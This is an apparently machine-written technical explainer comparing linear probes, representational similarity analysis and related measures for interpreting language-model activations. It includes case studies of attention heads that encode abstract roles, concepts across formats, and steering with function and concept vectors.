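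The score of −1 also depends on having only four prompts. With many prompts near each corner, half of the same-task pairs would be the closest of all pairs and half would be the farthest apart. The two halves would cancel out and leave a score near 0, which is easy to mistake for a sign that the component ignores the task.

### Reading the two results together

In the table below, a probe result is high if its accuracy on new prompts is well above that of a suitable control, and an RSA score is high if it is close to its ceiling.

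| Linear probe | RSA | What the results support |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The task is linearly readable and accounts for much of the arrangement of the activations |
| High | Low | The task is linearly readable, but other properties account for most of the distances |
| Low | High | The probe probably had too little training data, or its test prompts differed from the others |
| Low | Low | The task is neither linearly readable nor prominent in the distances, but it may be encoded nonlinearly |

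A low probe result with a high RSA score is suspicious, because a linear boundary between two tasks must exist if every same-task pair is closer in Euclidean distance than every different-task pair.

To see why, suppose no linear probe separates the antonym activations from the plural activations. Then some weighted average of the antonym activations equals some weighted average of the plural activations. With those weights, the average squared distance between the tasks equals the mean of the two within-task averages. But that is impossible if every distance between the tasks is larger than every distance within them.

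The argument applies only to the prompts used in the RSA. A probe can still fail on prompts with new names or a new format, and if it does, the RSA score may not hold for those prompts either. The argument also requires perfect separation, so it does not apply to a middling RSA score.

As with either method alone, none of these combinations shows that the model uses the task information. In one experiment, a classifier could still decode an abstract pattern after researchers had removed the heads that grouped problems by it. *Representational Evidence* suggests adding patching, or analysing the weights to check whether a later component reads from the directions that encode the task.

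### Which changes each measure ignores

The four-point example illustrates a general difference. Suppose an invertible matrix T stretches, shears or rotates the activations. For any probe weights w, there are new weights w′ such that w′ · Th = w · h for every activation vector h, so a probe can do as well on the transformed activations as on the originals.

RSA is stricter. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves that RSA with Euclidean distance depends only on the dot products between activations, since

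|h_i − h_j|² = h_i · h_i + h_j · h_j − 2(h_i · h_j)

A rotation preserves every dot product, but stretching the space along one direction does not. The next table compares a probe with no limit on its weights with RSA under two distance measures.

| Change to the activations | Linear probe | Euclidean RSA | Cosine RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate them all | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiply them all by one positive number | Same | Same | Same |
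| Add one vector to them all | Same | Same | Can change |
| Stretch one direction | Same | Can change | Can change |
| Rescale each activation separately | Can change | Can change | Same |

In practice the difference is smaller because many probes penalise large weights. Reading a coordinate of ±1 takes larger weights than reading one of ±20, so these probes are also sensitive to stretching.

A measure that ignores too many kinds of change can miss how a network reorganises its inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) discusses mutual information, a measure of shared information that stays the same under any reversible transformation. In a network whose layers are all reversible, the mutual information between any two layers is the same, so it can't show where the reorganisation happens. An unlimited linear probe misses less, but it still can't detect a reorganisation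 that consists only of reversible linear changes.

### Similarity as agreement between readouts

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, connect some similarity measures directly to linear readouts. Their construction starts with two sets of activations for the same M prompts, stored as matrices X and Y with one row per prompt and centred so that every column averages zero. Each prompt gets a target number, and z is the list of targets. A linear readout of X has weights w and produces the values Xw. The best weights maximise

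(1/M) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀGw

The first term is larger when the readout agrees more closely with the targets, and the second is a penalty whose form depends on the matrix G. The weights v for the best readout of Y are found in the same way. The dot product of Xw and Yv measures how well the two readouts agree on that target.

Harvey and colleagues average this agreement over random targets that are uncorrelated across prompts and have equal variance. With a penalty on the size of the weights, the normalised average is exactly linear CKA (centered kernel alignment), a method related to RSA that compares two sets of activations through their dot products. With a penalty on the size of the readout's output, the average gives a measure based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds directions in the two sets whose values correlate.

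The two penalties explain much of the difference between RSA and probes. In the original four-point example, CKA between the activations and the task labels is 0.01, while CKA with the format labels is almost 1. Multiplying the task coordinate by 20 raises the first value to 0.97 and lowers the second to 0.24. CCA, like a probe, finds a perfect correlation with both sets of labels in both cases. CKA behaves like RSA here because its penalty discourages the large weights needed to read a small coordinate.

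Weighting directions by their variance can hide task information. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) found that CKA failed to detect changes outside the ten directions along which activations vary most, and a task variable could easily lie outside those ten.

The readout result does not cover RSA based on ranks, and it applies to regression onto numerical targets, not classification. It also averages over every possible kind of target, most of which have nothing to do with the task, so readouts from two layers could agree well on average and still differ on the indirect object's name. Harvey and colleagues suggest that researchers with a specific hypothesis could fix the target instead of averaging.

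### Matching readouts without matching distances

Two networks can have a low RSA similarity score even when they agree perfectly under a linear map. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove this in *Contravariance Theory* with two features, where a feature is a list of one value per input. Network A has one unit for each feature. Network B has M identical units for the first feature and one for the second. The next layer in B divides its original weight on the first feature equally among the M copies, so both networks compute the same function. A linear map can also turn either network's activations into the other's.

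Their similarity matrices, before centring, are

A: f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ

B: M f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ

As M grows, the first feature dominates B's matrix. The RSA score between A and B (here a Pearson correlation instead of Spearman's) approaches a limit below 1, even though a linear map still matches the two networks perfectly. If the two features' similarity patterns are uncorrelated and equally strong, the limit is about 0.71.

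Copying a feature M times has the same effect on Euclidean distances as multiplying it by √M. Multiplying the task coordinate by 20 in the four-point example is therefore equivalent to giving the component 400 copies of that coordinate.

Yamins and Nayebi also propose corrections. One scales every distinct feature to the same length and counts it once, however many units carry it. Under their assumptions, which include exact linear agreement at two adjacent layers and no redundant features in the reduced networks, the corrected similarity matrices are identical. Applying this to a language model would first require identifying its distinct features, which is hard. The correction also discards the features' relative sizes, which a researcher studying how a layer organises its inputs may want to keep.

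*Not All Solutions Are Created Equal* (2025) examines the same problem in two-layer linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse exactly. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, and moving among them can change the similarity matrix freely. The paper concludes that RSA reliably tracks function in these networks only when extra constraints leave a single possible similarity matrix. Two such constraints are requiring the smallest possible weights and requiring the smallest activations. They lead to different matrices, though, so networks that compute the same function under different constraints still match imperfectly.

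### Learning how much each property contributes

Some methods fall between RSA and probing. They model distances, as RSA does, but fit weights to the data, as a probe does. Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Metric-Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles of Linguistic Features in BERT's Representations*, use this model in its simplest form:

d²(i, j) ≈ Σ w_f × δ_f(i, j)

The sum runs over the properties the researcher has listed. δ_f(i, j) is 1 if sentences i and j differ in property f and 0 otherwise, and the weights w_f can't be negative. The researcher fits the weights to best predict the squared distances between activations.

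On the original four points, the exact solution is a weight of 400 for format and 4 for task. Both properties therefore affect the distances, but task contributes a hundredth as much as format, which neither the probe nor the two RSA scores could show. Because the method fits weights, it has to be tested on new sentences, as a probe does. If the researcher forgets to list a property, the method can also miss its effect or attribute it to a correlated property.

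An earlier variant, feature-reweighted RSA, also learns a weight for each feature. Jalouzot and colleagues object that the distances it predicts may break the basic rules of a distance, for example by being negative.

They applied their method to BERT, recording the vector for a special token that summarises the sentence. One set of 522 short sentences varied in nine properties, including tense and whether the sentence was a statement or a question. A linear classifier could read each of the four most important properties almost perfectly from every layer, but the properties' contributions to the distances between vectors changed with depth. Tense mattered most at layer 5, and the person of the subject ("He smiles" or "I smile") contributed significantly only from layer 7 on. In an untrained BERT, the contributions stayed largely constant across layers.

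The distances show that the representation of these properties changes across the twelve layers, whereas the classifier results alone would suggest that it stays the same. The untrained network shows no such change, which suggests that BERT learned it. The order of the four properties was also the same in 25 other trained copies of BERT.

The implications of the change for BERT's computation are less certain. Jalouzot and colleagues argue that activations close together have similar effects on later layers, so properties that create large distances are likely to matter more. That is reasonable if later layers give similar weight to every direction. But a later layer's weights can multiply a small coordinate by 20, as in the four-point example, and turn a small difference in its input into a large one in its output.

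### Testing similarity measures against ablation

Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024), in *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, tested whether similarity measures track the information a network uses or the information a decoder can find. They ablated groups of units and compared the change in each similarity measure with the changes in how well a linear decoder could read the representation and how well the network performed. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes what appears to be the same set-up, in which researchers deleted neurons from the linear layers of ImageNet classifiers.

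Every measure that Hayne and colleagues tested was more sensitive to what the decoder could extract than to the network's performance. CKA and Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of activations onto another and measures the remaining mismatch, did better on average than measures based on CCA. Their advantage was smaller when the measures were compared with performance.

This is a reason not to treat similarity as a substitute for ablation, but it is indirect evidence about RSA on circuits. The experiment compared intact representations with damaged ones and did not test whether a hypothesis matrix identifies the heads that matter for a task.

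*Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) compared similarity measures with networks' behaviour. According to Yamins and Nayebi, RSA and CKA tracked behaviour better than ridge regression, a linear mapping that penalises large weights, but many of the networks had random filters and performed poorly. They predict that ridge regression would do better than RSA and CKA among networks that perform a hard task well, but have not yet tested this.

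*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) finds that as representational similarity approached its maximum, the chance of high functional similarity approached 1, but high functional similarity was also common when representational similarity was low. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) found something similar by feeding one network's activations, after a fitted linear map and shift, into the later layers of another. Combined networks that performed well could have quite different CKA values.

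Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, tested RSA and CKA on networks deliberately organised differently. They trained small image networks to recognise handwritten digits and gave some of them an extra training objective that pushed individual units to specialise in one digit. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. Across 20 training runs of each kind, the average RSA score was 0.958 for the ordinary networks and 0.961 for the specialised ones, not a significant difference. CKA was 0.976 for both.

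The networks did differ in other ways. The specialised ones used more digit-specific pathways and averaged lower accuracy on heavily blurred images (28.2% against 31.8%). RSA is largely insensitive to how a network divides computation among its units, because many arrangements of units produce the same distances. Two networks can also match on clear images but diverge on blurred ones that the RSA didn't include. Scoring attention heads separately gives some detail about what each part of a model does, but it doesn't show how computation is divided among the entries of a head's output.

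### When to use each method

A probe is better than RSA for testing whether information is available at all. Models can store important information in directions along which activations vary little, and a later component can learn to amplify those directions. A probe can find such a direction even when it contributes almost nothing to the distances that RSA compares. The direction also gives researchers something specific to intervene on. If patching only the part of an activation along that direction changes the answer, that is evidence that the model uses the information.

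RSA is better suited than a linear probe to questions about organisation, such as whether an attention head's output depends more on the task than on the format. It compares the two properties on the same activations without training a classifier that could memorise names. It can also test hypotheses about degrees of similarity, such as whether synonym prompts resemble antonym prompts more than they resemble translation prompts, which a set of separate yes-or-no probes would not show directly.

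When the RSA score is low, researchers need both methods to judge whether a circuit's layers organise information by task, because the layers may not encode the task or another property may have a larger effect on the distances. If a linear probe predicts the task well on new prompts, researchers can use partial correlations or a learned metric to estimate how much the task contributes to the distances. If the linear probe also fails, they can use a small nonlinear probe with a control task to check for an arrangement like the square.

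Both methods can also help test a claim that a head represents a task in the same way across formats. A probe trained on open-ended prompts and tested on multiple-choice ones shows whether the same boundary separates the tasks in both formats. The probe could succeed even if the format moved every activation a long way in an unrelated direction, as in the original four-point example. RSA would show how large that movement was compared with the differences between tasks.

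## Heads that represent abstract roles or literal tokens

The output of an attention head that helps a model continue a pattern could represent either the next token's role in the pattern or the token itself. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used RSA to distinguish these two possibilities in Llama-3.1 70B, a Meta language model with 80 layers of 64 heads each.

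Their prompts contain two complete sequences of three tokens and the start of a third:

iac ilege iac / ptest yi ptest / ks ixe

Both complete sequences follow the rule ABA, in which the third token repeats the first, so the model should continue with "ks". Under the rule ABB, it should continue with "ixe". The researchers drew the tokens at random from the vocabulary, so what the model has learned about particular words doesn't help it find the answer. The model got 95% of the prompts right.

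Yang and colleagues propose that three groups of heads solve the task in turn. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, act at the third token of each complete sequence. They compare it with the two tokens before it and output the role it repeats, which is A for both "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest". Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, act at the end of the prompt and use the roles from the earlier sequences to predict the next role. Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the token with the predicted role in the unfinished sequence and output it.

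If this account is right, the first two groups of heads should produce similar outputs for prompts that call for the same role, while the retrieval heads should do so for prompts that call for the same token.

### How patching located the heads

The researchers chose the heads by activation patching before they ran any RSA. To find heads that carry a role, they paired prompts with opposite rules but the same answer:

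| Prompt | Rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| iac ilege iac / ptest yi ptest / ks ixe | ABA | ks |
| ilege iac iac / yi ptest ptest / ixe ks | ABB | ks |

Suppose a head's output from the second prompt replaces its output in the first. If the output carries the role, the patch replaces A with B, so the model should take the second token of "ks ixe" and answer "ixe", which is wrong for both original prompts. If the output carries the literal answer, the patch replaces "ks" with "ks" and nothing should change.

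The causal score measures how far the patch moves the model towards the new answer:

s = [f*(new) − f*(old)] − [f(new) − f(old)]

Here f and f* are the scores the model gives a token before and after patching. Patching at the third token of each complete sequence identified the symbol abstraction heads, and patching at the end of the prompt identified the symbolic induction heads. For the retrieval heads, the researchers paired prompts that have the same rule but end in "ks ixe" and "ixe ks", which changes the answer but not the role.

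The researchers kept only the heads that passed a permutation test that allowed for all 5,120 heads in the model.

The heads' attention patterns also fit the proposal. In the symbol abstraction heads, the third token of a sequence attends to the first token under ABA and to the second under ABB. The symbolic induction heads attend from the end of the prompt to the third tokens of the earlier sequences. The retrieval heads attend to whichever token of the unfinished sequence is the answer.

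### Four prompts for each set of tokens

For the RSA, Yang and colleagues drew 40 sets of tokens and made four prompts from each. The table shows the first sequence and the unfinished one.

| Prompt | First sequence | Unfinished sequence | Role | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | iac ilege iac | ks ixe | A | ks |
| 2 | iac ilege iac | ixe ks | A | ixe |
| 3 | ilege iac iac | ixe ks | B | ks |
| 4 | ilege iac iac | ks ixe | B | ixe |

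Prompt 1 shares its role with prompt 2 and its answer with prompt 3. Prompt 4 has the same unfinished sequence as prompt 1 but a different role and answer.

The two hypotheses predict different similarity matrices. If the rows and columns list the role A prompts first, the role matrix has two solid blocks of high similarity, because any two prompts with the same role should match, whatever their tokens. The token matrix is almost empty, because each prompt shares its answer with only one other. Its matches form the main diagonal, where each prompt is compared with itself, and a thin parallel band on either side.

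The design separates role from token less well for the symbol abstraction heads. These heads act before the unfinished sequence begins, and Llama's heads cannot use later tokens, so their input is the same in prompts 1 and 2, and the same in prompts 3 and 4. The third token of the first sequence is also "iac" in all four prompts. A diagonal band for these heads shows that two prompts built from the same tokens stay similar when the rule changes, but it does not show which shared token is responsible.

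### How well each group matched

In the first version of the paper, Yang and colleagues judged the match by eye from plots of the matrices. The June 2025 version adds scores, using Pearson correlations instead of Spearman correlations.

| Heads | Role score | Token score |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

Each group of heads fits its own predicted matrix better than the other matrix. But the plots for the first two groups also show the diagonal bands, so the researchers conclude that these heads keep some information about the tokens.

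The bands are more important than they appear from the scores, because a property that few pairs share can barely affect a correlation. The 160 prompts make 12,720 pairs, of which 6,320 share a role and only 80 share an answer. If sharing a role and sharing an answer raised similarity by the same amount, and nothing else had any effect, the role score would be 0.99 and the token score 0.08.

The published scores allow a rough estimate of the size of each effect. For the symbolic induction heads, sharing an answer raised similarity by about three-quarters as much as sharing a role, despite the token score of 0.03. For the symbol abstraction heads, sharing tokens had roughly two to three times the effect of sharing a role. For the retrieval heads, sharing an answer had more than 15 times the effect of sharing a role. The first two groups do organise prompts by role across the whole set, but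 two prompts with the same tokens can still have very similar representations when their roles differ.

Part of the token effect may be unrelated to the answer, since prompts with the same answer also share all their other tokens. Comparing prompt 1 with prompt 4 would help check this, but the published scores don't separate out those pairs.

The researchers also trained a linear probe to read the role from the heads' outputs and tested it on prompts with entirely new tokens. It was 98.6% accurate for the symbol abstraction heads and 98.1% for the symbolic induction heads. Both groups therefore encode the role in some directions of their output, in much the same way for any tokens. Other directions vary with the tokens and add to the distances.

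The role scores were also higher on prompts that the model answered correctly. For the symbolic induction heads, the averages were 0.63 on correct answers and 0.49 on errors; for the symbol abstraction heads, they were 0.52 and 0.47. Both differences were significant. This links the role structure to success on the task, although something else that makes the model fail on a prompt might also disturb the heads' outputs.

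### Inside the heads

An attention head computes three smaller vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. The query at one position and the key at another determine how much the first position attends to the second, and the head then collects the value from the second. Yang and colleagues also ran RSA on these vectors.

In the retrieval heads, the queries were organised by role (0.57, against 0.06 for token) and the values by token (0.55, against 0.07 for role). The proposed circuit requires this pattern because its retrieval heads search by role and return a token. An RSA of the outputs alone would have shown only the organisation by token.

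The queries and keys of the symbolic induction heads might encode a token's position within its sequence or the role of the token before it. The original ABA and ABB prompts could not distinguish these hypotheses because both predict the same matrix. The researchers therefore switched to longer rules (AABA, ABCB and ABCC), for which the predictions differ. The position hypothesis scored 0.63 for the queries and 0.73 for the keys, while the preceding-role hypothesis scored 0.33 and 0.29.

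The heads' outputs are ambiguous in a similar way, and the researchers did not test this. The next role is A whenever the rule is ABA, and B whenever it is ABB. A head that wrote "the next role is A" would therefore produce the same two blocks as one that wrote "the rule is ABA" or "copy the first token". Testing more rules, including several that end in the same role, could distinguish a head that writes the next role from one that writes the rule.

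### What the averaging can hide

Each score in the table describes a group of heads, not an individual head. Yang and colleagues averaged the similarity matrices of all the significant heads in each group, giving more weight to heads with higher causal scores, and then compared the average with each hypothesis.

Suppose a group has two heads. One has a causal score of 0.4 and groups prompts purely by role, and the other has a causal score of 0.1 and groups them purely by token. The weighted average has strong blocks and faint bands, as it would if every head encoded mostly role and a little token. So the bands in the first two groups could come from many heads that each keep some token information, or from a few that keep a lot.

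Averaging the heads' matrices can also raise a score, because quirks of individual heads cancel out. The figures above for correct answers, 0.52 and 0.63, average the heads' separate scores. They are only slightly below the 0.56 and 0.69 for the averaged matrices, so the typical head in both groups seems to follow role fairly well. The researchers don't report how much the heads vary, or how heads outside the circuit score at the same depth.

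### What RSA added to the causal evidence

Patching had already shown that the first two groups carry information about the role. If a head's output were the same for both rules, swapping the outputs could not change the answer. But each patch came from a prompt with the same tokens, so a head could have one code for "ks in role A" and an unrelated code for "ptest in role A", and patching would still change the answer. RSA compares prompts across all 40 sets of tokens, so it can show that the codes for role A resemble one another.

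The attention patterns show that a symbol abstraction head attends from the third token to its earlier copy, but they don't show what the head writes. It might copy the token itself, as the Name Mover Heads do in the IOI circuit. The RSA and the probe on new tokens provide the evidence that it also writes a role.

Neither establishes that later layers use the shared part of the code. A head could write both a role vector that is the same for all tokens and a token-specific vector, and the model might rely on the token-specific one. Testing whether later layers use the shared part requires an intervention that changes only that part.

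### Small models trained from scratch

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) carried out such an intervention on models they trained, most of which had the same design as GPT-2 small. Each prompt had one complete sequence and two tokens of a second, with no separators.

Patching located three symbol abstraction heads in layer 1, the model's first. Li and Webb again averaged the heads' similarity matrices, weighted by causal score, and found that prompts with the same rule were highly similar regardless of their tokens. They judged this from the plot and did not report a correlation.

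The other two groups of heads did not appear. Instead, the residual stream at the last position stores the two tokens of the unfinished sequence in separate sets of directions, one for each role. Successive layers then rotate these directions, depending on the rule, until the correct token lies where the output layer can read it.

Li and Webb tested this with probes on prompts that always ended in the same two tokens, in either order. They trained a probe under one rule to predict whether a particular one of these tokens was the answer, then tested it under the other rule. That token is the answer if it comes first under ABA or second under ABB. A probe that has learned the token's role will therefore get every prediction wrong under the new rule, while one that has learned the answer will get every prediction right. The probes tracked the role perfectly in the first five layers and the answer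 perfectly from the eighth layer on, with the change occurring in layers six and seven.

RSA could easily miss this kind of computation, because prompts from a single rule would give the same matrix before and after the rotation. Only the distances between ABA and ABB prompts would reveal the rotation.

For the intervention, Li and Webb averaged the residual stream at the third token separately over 1,000 ABA prompts and 1,000 ABB prompts. On a new ABA prompt, they subtracted the ABA average at that token and added the ABB average, in every layer at once. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the model then gives the answer the opposite rule would require. Because the test prompts use new tokens, a high flip rate means the model relies on a representation of the rule that is shared across tokens.

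The flip rate rose from near 0% with 200 distinct training examples to 100% with 100,000 or more. The low rate is little evidence by itself, since models trained on so few examples failed on new prompts and had no general solution to flip. Varying the number of distinct tokens is more informative, because models trained with a vocabulary of 100 did solve new prompts but had a flip rate of only 5%. The rate was close to 100% with a vocabulary of 500 or more. With 100 tokens, training on ten rules instead of two raised the flip rate to 95%.

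Models can therefore solve the task without a shared representation of the rule, and diverse data makes them more likely to develop one. With small vocabularies, the flip rate eventually rose if training continued long after the models had mastered the task. Networks without attention also reached a 100% flip rate, so the shared representation doesn't have to come from attention heads.

Li and Webb report no RSA for the models with low flip rates. If those models' heads showed the same two blocks, that would be direct evidence that similarity by rule can exist in a model that doesn't depend on it.

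### Binding an attribute to a name

Li and Webb ran a second test in which the model has to match entities with attributes. For example, given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the answer is "tall", though the actual prompts used arbitrary tokens. The hypothesis was that the model gives both members of a pair the same label, based on whether the pair comes first or second.

Each of 20 problems had two versions, the equivalent of "Alice friendly Bob tall Alice" and "Bob tall Alice friendly Alice". Both versions end in the same token, but the earlier pair containing that token moves from first place to second. Heads that represent the pair's position should produce two blocks, and heads that represent a token should produce a diagonal band linking the two versions of each problem.

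Patching again separated an earlier group of heads from a later one. The earlier group, two heads in the first layer, had a strong two-block matrix. The later group, spread over several of the following layers, had both the blocks and the diagonal band. Li and Webb averaged over heads, as before, and judged both matrices by eye.

This fits a process that first finds the right pair and then retrieves its attribute. But the two versions of a problem share every token, including the answer, so the band can't show whether the later heads carry "Alice", "friendly" or both. Changing the attributes while keeping the entities would help distinguish these possibilities.

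### A rule within one task

Each of these analyses uses prompts from a single task, so the blocks are evidence about a task variable (the rule, or the role it implies) and not about task identity. ABA and ABB have the same format and the same kind of answer, so even if they are counted as two tasks, they are very similar ones.

Yang and colleagues also studied two other tasks, using patching rather than RSA. One used letter strings, in which "i j k" becomes "i j l", and the other used pairs of synonyms or antonyms. All three stages appeared in both tasks, in the same order of depth, but the individual heads overlapped only partly. Across all the model's heads, the causal scores for symbolic induction in the sequence task correlated at 0.42 with those for letter strings and 0.36 with those for word pairs.

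The heads that matter do not always overlap, even within a task. For word pairs, the symbolic induction scores for synonyms and antonyms had a correlation of −0.63, so heads that mattered more for one relation tended to matter less for the other.

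## Heads that group prompts by concept across formats

Opiełka and colleagues used their 1,050 prompts to compare two ways of choosing attention heads: by causal effect on the answer and by RSA score. The two resulting sets had almost no heads in common.

### Seven concepts in three formats

Opiełka and colleagues use seven tasks, which they call concepts: antonym, synonym, category (apple → fruit), cause and effect (rain → wet), translation, past tense, and plural. Each concept has 50 prompts in each of three formats, which makes 21 datasets. The formats are open-ended in English, open-ended in another language, and multiple-choice. Open-ended prompts give five worked examples, and multiple-choice prompts give three.

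The model answers multiple-choice prompts with an option's letter, so a head that groups multiple-choice and open-ended antonym prompts together can't be doing so because their answers match.

The researchers ran the prompts through four openly available models: the 8 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and the 7 and 72 billion parameter versions of Qwen 2.5.

### Two rankings of the same heads

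The causal ranking orders heads by how much the probability of the right answer rises, averaged over the datasets, when a head's output is patched in from intact prompts. The top heads are called function-vector heads, after work by Todd and colleagues in 2024, who summed the average outputs of such heads on prompts for one task and called the result a function vector. Adding the function vector for antonyms to the residual stream on the bare prompt "fast:" can make a model answer "slow".

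RSA ranks heads by how well the cosine similarities between each head's outputs fit the same-concept hypothesis. The top-ranked heads are the concept-vector heads, and the sum of their outputs is a concept vector.

With seven equal classes, the score can't go much above 0.61. A head can reach part of that maximum without representing a concept similarly across formats, because a third of the pairs that share a concept also share a format. A head that groups prompts perfectly by concept within each format, but has random similarities otherwise, would score about 0.20. If it also grouped prompts by concept across the two open-ended formats, but not between either of them and multiple choice, it would score about 0.33, more than half the maximum. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* cautions that a very similar score does not prove format invariance. Scoring only the pairs that differ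 in format would be a stricter test.

The score also favours heads that respond to all seven concepts. A head that grouped antonym prompts perfectly in every format, but had random similarities for everything else, would score only about 0.09. Opiełka and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion may miss such heads and suggest a separate RSA for each concept. Their causal ranking has a similar bias because it averages each head's effect across the seven concepts, including those where the effect is near zero. A head that both recognised antonyms and caused the model to produce them could therefore rank low on both lists.

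### How far the rankings overlap

The next table shows how many heads appear near the top of both rankings. The last column, calculated separately, shows the overlap expected between two random sets of 100 heads.

| Model | Heads in total | Shared in top 5 | Shared in top 20 | Shared in top 100 | Expected in top 100 by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0 | 1 | 28 | 9.8 |
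| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 784 | 0 | 4 | 39 | 12.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5,120 | 0 | 1 | 13 | 2.0 |

The five heads with the largest causal effects and the five that best group prompts by concept have no members in common. This rules out a close match between the two rankings, but it doesn't show that they overlap less than chance would predict, because two unrelated rankings would usually share none either. Even in Qwen 2.5 7B, the smallest model, two random sets of five heads have no member in common about 97% of the time.

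Further down the lists, the rankings share about three to seven times as many heads as expected by chance, and the excess is statistically significant in all four models. The two scores are therefore weakly positively related. Depth alone could explain this, because heads from similar layers tend to rank high on both lists, while the chance figures are calculated as if every head in the model were equally likely to be chosen. Most heads have patching effects close to zero, so the lower part of the causal list also contains many heads with little effect.

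An overlap of 6 in 100 is much smaller than the overlap between two causal rankings in an earlier version of the study, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) ranked heads by patching on English antonym prompts, then again after adding French and multiple-choice antonym prompts. The two rankings shared 89% of their top 100 heads, though both used the English prompts.

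Causal rankings of heads can also differ from each other. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared prompts that give worked examples of a task with prompts that describe it in an instruction. They ranked heads by patching in both cases, and the two top-20 lists shared only four heads in Llama 3.1 8B and seven in Llama 3.2 3B. A small overlap between two lists of heads can therefore result from a change in how the prompt states the task alone, without a divide between heads that cause an answer and heads that represent a concept.

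### Why layer averages hide the split

When Opiełka and colleagues averaged the scores of all the heads in each layer, the causal and RSA profiles looked similar, with both scores rising at about the same depth. The averages alone would suggest that the same parts of the model score high on both measures.

Suppose a layer has 64 heads. One has a causal effect of 0.1 and an RSA score of 0, another has an RSA score of 0.5 and no causal effect, and the other 62 score 0 on both. The layer's average causal effect is 0.0016 and its average RSA score is 0.008. These averages would be the same if a single head had both the causal effect and the RSA score. A researcher who compared layers would find that both averages peak in this one, but could not tell whether they came from one head or two.

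Running RSA on the layer's combined output wouldn't solve the problem, because a concept-vector head could arrange that output by concept while a different head in the same layer affected the answer. Showing that a layer in a circuit both organises prompts by task and drives the task therefore requires scores for individual heads.

### Grouping by format and grouping by concept

In Llama 3.1 70B, the function vectors of prompts in the same format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90. The function vectors of antonym and plural prompts in multiple choice were almost alike, while those for one concept in open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal. Concept vectors grouped prompts by concept across all the formats. They still reflected format to some extent, with an average similarity of 0.55 between prompts in the same format.

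Format mattered even when the kind of answer was the same. The function vectors for multiple-choice prompts still formed a separate cluster after the researchers rewrote the prompts so that the model had to answer with a word instead of a letter.

Function-vector heads carry information about the concept. Three heads ranked in the top ten by causal effect for all three formats, and within multiple-choice prompts, their outputs grouped by concept. But for any one concept, their outputs on open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly at right angles. The researchers conclude that these heads represent something like "antonym in multiple choice", and that any representation of the concept shared across formats is not linearly accessible.

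Their patching results make that conclusion less certain. They patched average outputs from one format into corrupted prompts in another. Outputs from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right answer on open-ended English prompts by up to 0.23, and outputs from French prompts raised it by up to 0.41. Later layers could evidently use something in the multiple-choice outputs to complete an open-ended task.

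A small concept component shared across formats could explain both findings. Suppose a head's output is the sum of a format vector of length 3 and a concept vector of length 1, and all the format and concept vectors are at right angles to one another. Two multiple-choice prompts with different concepts then have a cosine similarity of 0.9. Two antonym prompts in different formats have a similarity of 0.1, but their outputs contain the same antonym vector, which a later layer could read in either format. A linear probe tested across formats would show whether the function-vector heads have such a shared component.

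The comparison between concept vectors and function vectors is also partly circular. The researchers report that concept vectors have higher concept scores, but they chose the concept-vector heads for having the highest concept scores, and they describe no separate set of prompts for the comparison. With 50 prompts in each dataset, chance probably explains little of the difference. The larger uncertainty is whether the same heads would rank highest with new words, new concepts or a fourth format. The circularity is less of a problem for the small overlap between the rankings, because the researchers didn't choose any heads for being absent from the other list.

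### Steering between two concepts

The researchers tested the vectors on new prompts that contain two competing concepts. Each prompt gives three examples of one concept, such as antonym, then two of translation from English to French, and ends with a new word. Left alone, the models tend to translate the word. The researchers tried to steer them back to the first concept by adding a vector to the residual stream at the last token:

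h ← h + αv

Here h is the residual stream after a chosen layer and α sets the strength. The vector v is the sum of the selected heads' average outputs over the 50 prompts for one concept in one format. The test uses open-ended English prompts, so vectors from French or multiple-choice prompts come from a different format.

For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B initially gave 49% probability to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points, after the researchers added each antonym vector.

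| Vector | Source prompts | Largest gains |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Open-ended English | "sweet" (+56), "fresh" (+16) |
| Function | Open-ended French | "su" (+31), "dou" (+27) |
| Function | Multiple choice | Opening bracket (+53), "A" (+1) |
| Concept | Open-ended English | "sweet" (+49), "fresh" (+8) |
| Concept | Open-ended French | "sweet" (+54), "fresh" (+9) |
| Concept | Multiple choice | "sweet" (+35), "fresh" (+12) |

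The tokens "su" and "dou" begin *sucré* and *doux*, French words for "sweet", so the function vector from French prompts moved the model towards an antonym in the wrong language. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts moved it towards the bracket that comes before an option letter. The concept vectors favoured "sweet" whichever format they came from.

Across the concepts and models, function vectors usually had a larger effect than concept vectors when the formats matched, but they often lost much of it when the formats differed, especially with multiple choice. Concept vectors kept their smaller effects more often. In the two larger models, function vectors from French prompts also made French translations more likely. Function vectors from Spanish prompts had almost as strong an effect on French translations, which suggests that these vectors carry a general signal for foreign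 languages.

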